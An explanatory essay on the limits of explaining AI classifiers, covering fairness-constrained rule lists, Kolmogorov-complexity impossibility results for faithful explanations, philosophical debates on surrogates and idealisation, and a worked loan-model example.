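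Two of the methods search through possible rule lists, so Jabbar Zare and colleagues made them reject any list with a disparity above 0.05 on the training data. This greatly reduced the disparities on new cases, had little effect on accuracy, and made the lists only slightly longer. The limit often made the predictions themselves more equal too. In one test on the COMPAS data, tightening it from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to reoffend from about 0.22 to 0.16, among models whose rules covered most defendants.

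The limit applies to groups, however, and equally accurate hybrid models could still treat the same person differently. Some gave the person a readable decision, while others sent that person's case to the random forest. This disagreement was most common when both parts of the model handled many cases, and it remained about as common after the limit was added.

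## Can a short account of a complex classifier be a true explanation?

A surrogate could still give the people whose cases go to the random forest a short account of how it decides. In the tests described earlier, though, readable surrogates usually disagreed with the original model on some cases. Better methods might reduce that disagreement, but by how much depends on how complicated the model's decisions are, which Kolmogorov complexity defines precisely.

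The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times, which is two million characters long but can be printed by the 19-character program print("01"*1000000). A record of two million coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly has no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand records of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record.

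The idea also works for classifiers:

K(f) = length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every possible input

A program for the 1,899-word spam filter could store each weight in 16 bits, which takes about 30,400 bits plus a few lines of code. A ten-word filter needs 160 bits for its weights and about 87 to record which words they belong to. These are upper limits, since a shorter program might do the same job. No general method can find the shortest program, so an auditor can't measure its length, K(f), although K(f) is useful in proofs.

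### A simpler account must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that if an account is clearly simpler than the model, measured by the length K of the shortest program that computes each, the two must give different outputs on at least one input. If the account g agreed with the model f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), and g would not be simpler.

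This is true almost by definition, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds. The one input could be an applicant who will never exist, such as a pregnant man. A big model can also compute a simple function. A single tree needs 924 leaves to copy the 11 voting trees described earlier exactly, but the rule "yes if at least six of these 11 conditions hold" also describes them exactly.

A similar argument gives a minimum number of mistakes. Anyone can make a short account perfect by attaching a list of the inputs it gets wrong. With 30 yes-or-no features, each entry takes 30 bits, so

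K(f) ≤ K(g) + 30 × (number of wrong inputs) + a small overhead

If the model is 3,000 bits more complex than the account, the account must be wrong on roughly 100 inputs or more. But there are over a billion possible inputs, so it could still be right on all but one in ten million. It could also be wrong on half of them, and we can only find out by testing its fidelity to the model.

Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The theorem above is not enough to support this, because one error in ten million cases is negligible for most purposes.

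### Good performance can make a complete account long

The result that Suzuki and Wang published in May 2026 also considers how well the AI performs. They treat an AI as a rule that gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x) when the input is x. This covers language models and image generators as well as classifiers. In bits, their inequality is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

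- −log₂ Q(y|x) measures performance when y is the correct output. It is 1 bit if the AI gives y a probability of one half and 10 bits if it gives y a probability of 1 in 1,024, so lower is better.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with x. It has |e| characters, each of which takes up to L bits (7 for plain English text).
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and it measures how complex the task is.
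- c is a negative constant that is the same for every AI.

An explanation is "completely faithful" here if a program can use it to calculate the AI's probability for every possible output, to any desired precision. The same program must work for all such explanations. Otherwise, a catalogue number would count as a faithful explanation as long as no two AIs shared one. Suzuki and Wang assume only that people can't understand an explanation that is too long. This is enough for an impossibility proof, even without a definition of "interpretable".

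The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Someone who has e can calculate the probability of every output and divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to those probabilities. Any number inside a segment identifies its output. A long segment contains a number with few digits, so a likely output gets a short code, with at most about −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The extra logarithm in the formula accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

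Suppose the correct reply to a request is a set of technical manuals, and no program shorter than ten million bits could write them from the request alone. If the AI is good enough for the code to take only two million bits, the other eight million must come from the explanation. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has at least 1.1 million characters. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed Suzuki and Wang cite, reading the explanation for one reply would take about 17 hours. The AI's own weights are also a completely faithful explanation, but reading a billion of them would take a person about four years without stopping.

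The same inequality holds on average over all inputs. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex task, good performance, an explanation people can understand and complete faithfulness can't all be combined. Few people would give up any of the first three, so Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and want governments to plan on that basis.

The result is much weaker for classifiers. The correct output for one applicant is "yes" or "no", which a tiny program can print, so the inequality sets no minimum length. A completely faithful explanation of one decision could be "approve, with probability 97%", which gives no reasons.

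To learn anything about a loan model from the proof, we have to treat a whole list of decisions as one output. Suppose the shortest program that lists who repaid among 10,000 applicants is 6,000 bits long, and the model's probabilities let us encode the same list in 5,000 bits. A faithful account of what the model does with these applications then needs at least about 1,000 bits, or 140 characters, and the constant in the proof could reduce that minimum to zero. If repayment depended more on chance, the minimum wouldn't rise much, because both the program and the code would get longer. So the proof doesn't rule out a short, completely faithful account of a good loan model.

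The obstacle is more serious for language models if writing good text is a complex task. Nobody can calculate C(y|x), so the evidence that the task is complex is historical. Suzuki and Wang point out that no program generated text well enough before large language models, which suggests that no short program can.

They also acknowledge that they haven't set any limit on nearly faithful explanations. People can still give a completely faithful account of part of a model's behaviour, which is close to Suzuki and Wang's suggestion to explain only the parts that matter for the application. Minimal sufficient subsets already do this. For example, the rule "Anyone with an income and a good credit history gets this loan, whatever else is on the form" is short, but it could be exactly true of a network with a billion weights.

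### Are simplified explanations just rationalisations?

Cynthia Rudin, who contributed to the work on COMPAS and scorecards described earlier, argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", as Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs*. If an explanation agreed with the model on every case, the bank could use it in place of the model. Otherwise it is wrong about some cases, and the people who read it can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Sullivan cites tests in which even the best method for ranking features agreed with the black box at most about 85% of the time. At that rate, about 15 people in 100 would get an explanation of a decision that the model didn't make.

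Rudin therefore recommends using a simple model from the start for high-stakes decisions. This is good advice wherever small models are about as accurate as large ones, as they seem to be for predicting reoffending. It is harder to follow elsewhere. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers think neural networks have a significant advantage in tasks such as translation and image recognition.

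"Must be wrong" is also too strong as a general claim. It applies to surrogates, which make a prediction for every case. A minimal sufficient subset covers only applicants who have the listed features, so it can't be wrong about the others.

Fleisher also defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalisation objection. Critics compare a surrogate to a person who invents a respectable reason for something they did on impulse, because it computes something quite different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both points but argues that surrogates can still explain, because many successful scientific models have the same two properties.

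The standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n and a constant R. One can derive it by assuming that the particles of the gas don't interact, which is false. It also gives slightly wrong answers for every real gas. But it correctly explains why a balloon expands as it rises, because the interactions between particles hardly matter at low pressure.

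Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. Some think that leaving out the interactions improves the explanation by showing that they make no difference. A list of seven features could be useful for the same reason, if the features it leaves out make no difference to the decision.

Fleisher holds that an explanation succeeds if it puts the people affected in a position to understand why the model made its decision. A surrogate could do this without perfect fidelity and without working the same way as the model.

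### When an idealisation deceives

Some idealisations are harmful. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

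The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what makes the nitrogen model worse. Sullivan's test, taken from the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory of idealisation, is whether the distortion affects anything that makes a difference to the result. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding terms that describe the interactions between molecules in more and more detail. These terms are close to zero at low pressure but not at high pressure, where physicists use a different law. People wanted to know from the nitrogen model who causes the pollution, and the five-kilometre limit changed the answer.

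Fleisher thinks that methods like LIME pass this test because they identify the features that make a difference. Sullivan examined the leading methods for ranking features and for finding the changes that would reverse a decision, and found that they often fail the test. Researchers have also built classifiers for which both LIME and SHAP do not show the most important feature. An explanation that leaves out the feature that decided the case is much more like the nitrogen model than the gas law.

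Whether a distortion is harmless also depends on what the explanation is for. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) discusses the short notes that Amazon attaches to its recommendations, such as "people who bought this also bought that". If the purpose is to make customers trust the site, Amazon can test the notes by measuring trust, and it doesn't matter whether they describe the algorithm correctly. If a bank judged its explanations in the same way, by counting how many rejected applicants complain, it would prefer whichever explanation soothed applicants most.

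Even a true explanation may be the wrong kind for the decision. Sullivan imagines a judge and a doctor who both use a model that considers people's postcodes. The doctor can reasonably tell a patient that people from the patient's area have a higher risk of cancer, because medicine often relies on averages. A prisoner who hears that people from the same area reoffend more often can reasonably reply that the decision should depend on what this particular prisoner would do.

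### Understanding the model or the world

So far this section has been about explaining the model itself, but people often want to use a model to understand something else, such as why patients fall ill. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty.

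Her main example of a simple model is the economist Thomas Schelling's from 1971, which places two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. Each coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. The board ends up segregated, although no coin needs a majority of its own kind around it. Anyone can follow this model completely, but knowing how the program works was not enough to explain why real cities are segregated. That also required evidence that real people move for similar reasons, and researchers found some about two decades later.

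Sullivan says much the same about Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. Its results show that past records are enough to predict schizophrenia better than earlier methods did. To learn why certain patients develop schizophrenia, doctors would need independent evidence that the patterns the network uses are related to the causes of the illness, which a complete list of its weights wouldn't provide.

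A case from the chapter on values supports both Sullivan and Rudin. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that the others could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But Sullivan recounts that a readable model trained on the same data rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did have a low death rate, because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers assumed that the network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network. They needed a readable model to find the rule, which supports Rudin. But the rule described the data correctly, and the researchers had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that it was dangerous, which supports Sullivan.

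Sullivan's argument doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model works, and she concedes that a black box can prevent them from finding out. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know why this model refused the loan, not why people in general fail to repay. Fleisher adds that even if we knew exactly which features of the world a network tracks, it would remain partly opaque, because those features are likely to be so complex that they look arbitrary to us.

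### Do people need an explanation at all?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that researchers pay too much attention to interpretability. According to Fleisher, one reason for her doubts is that there is little agreement on what the word means. Her more important argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be better ways to achieve that goal.

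Burrell similarly suggests that testing a classifier for discrimination may not require answering "why". An auditor could take 10,000 of the bank's past applications, change only the applicant's sex, and count how many decisions change. If 300 accepted men would have been rejected if listed as women, but only 20 accepted women would have been rejected if listed as men, the auditor has evidence of discrimination against women without knowing how the model works.

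The auditor should also compare how often the model is wrong about men and about women, because the first test misses proxies such as occupation. Neither test is harder to run on a model with 42 features than on one with seven. However, to fix a gap in error rates, the bank may first need to know which features cause it.

Krishnan's argument is weaker when people are entitled to the explanation itself. US lenders have to give rejected applicants the actual reasons for the decision, and a report showing that the model treats men and women alike would not be a substitute.

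### A seven-feature account of a loan model

Lumadjeng and colleagues pruned a loan-default model from 42 features to seven with almost no loss of accuracy. Their model is a good test of all these positions. Suppose the lender keeps using the full equation and offers the smaller one, which I'll call the short rule, as an explanation.

Both equations multiply features together, so the full score is the short rule's score times a factor from the other 35 features. The table gives invented scores for three borrowers. The lender flags a loan as risky if the score is above 1.

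| Borrower | Short rule's score | Factor from the other 35 features | Full score | Short rule | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.00 | 0.9 | 2.70 | risky | risky |
| Ben | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | risky | safe |
| Carla | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.14 | safe | risky |

Rudin would ask which equation makes the decisions. If the full one does, the short rule is wrong about Ben and Carla, and neither can see this from the short rule alone. She would also ask why the lender doesn't switch to the short rule, which would make the explanation exact with almost no loss of accuracy. It is hard to think of a good reason not to switch for this model.

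Fleisher would ask whether the short rule lets the borrowers understand the decisions made about them. It does for Ana, because her seven features put her far above the cutoff and the other 35 barely matter. Carla's seven features would have classed her as safe, so she was flagged because of features the rule leaves out, and the rule doesn't let her understand why.

Sullivan's test gives the same results and also lets the lender identify borrowers like Carla in advance. The lender can calculate the factor from the other 35 features for every borrower. Suppose it always lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Then the short rule must agree with the full model whenever the short rule's score is below 0.8 or above 1.25. The lender could offer the short rule as an explanation only in those cases and give everyone else an account based on all 42 features. The short rule would then be a completely faithful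 account of part of the model's behaviour, which is consistent with the proofs. But this agreement is guaranteed only if the range holds. The range among past borrowers might not hold for new ones, and a range that covers every possible borrower might be too wide to be useful.

To advise a borrower, the lender also needs evidence about what affects repayment, not just the score. A larger last payment lowers the score, so someone could borrow money from a friend, make one big payment and get a safer score without being any more able to repay the loan. The short rule would explain the new score perfectly but would still be bad advice.

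Krishnan would ask what the explanation is for. To check the full model for discrimination, the lender should test it directly, because one of the 35 features the short rule leaves out could be a proxy for a protected trait.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* sets a more practical standard, under which a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the question, helps the listener act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. "The algorithm said no" is true but fails the second condition. The short rule may be close enough to the truth for most existing borrowers, but it mostly uses data from after the loan was made, so it couldn't explain a refusal to a new applicant even if it matched the classifier more closely.

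Much of the disagreement among Rudin, Fleisher, Sullivan and Krishnan arises because they address different questions. Rudin and Fleisher ask about the model, Sullivan's work on link uncertainty is about the world, and Krishnan asks whether either question needs an answer. All four can accept that the short rule is right about Ana and wrong about Carla.

Rudin and Fleisher do disagree about whether an explanation that is sometimes wrong is good enough for the people who depend on it. The comparison with the gas law only partly supports Fleisher. Physicists know that the law fails at high pressure, and they can measure the pressure, but Carla can't tell on her own whether the short rule fails in her case. If the lender tells her that her case is too close to the cutoff for the short rule, most of Rudin's objection no longer applies. If it doesn't, she is left with a wrong explanation that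 looks just as convincing as Ana's.

For this loan model, replacing the full equation is easier than working out where the short rule fails. When no simple model is good enough, a lender or a hospital has to choose between a more accurate system with an incomplete explanation and a less accurate one that people can check. The proofs can't be used to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up to make checking possible.
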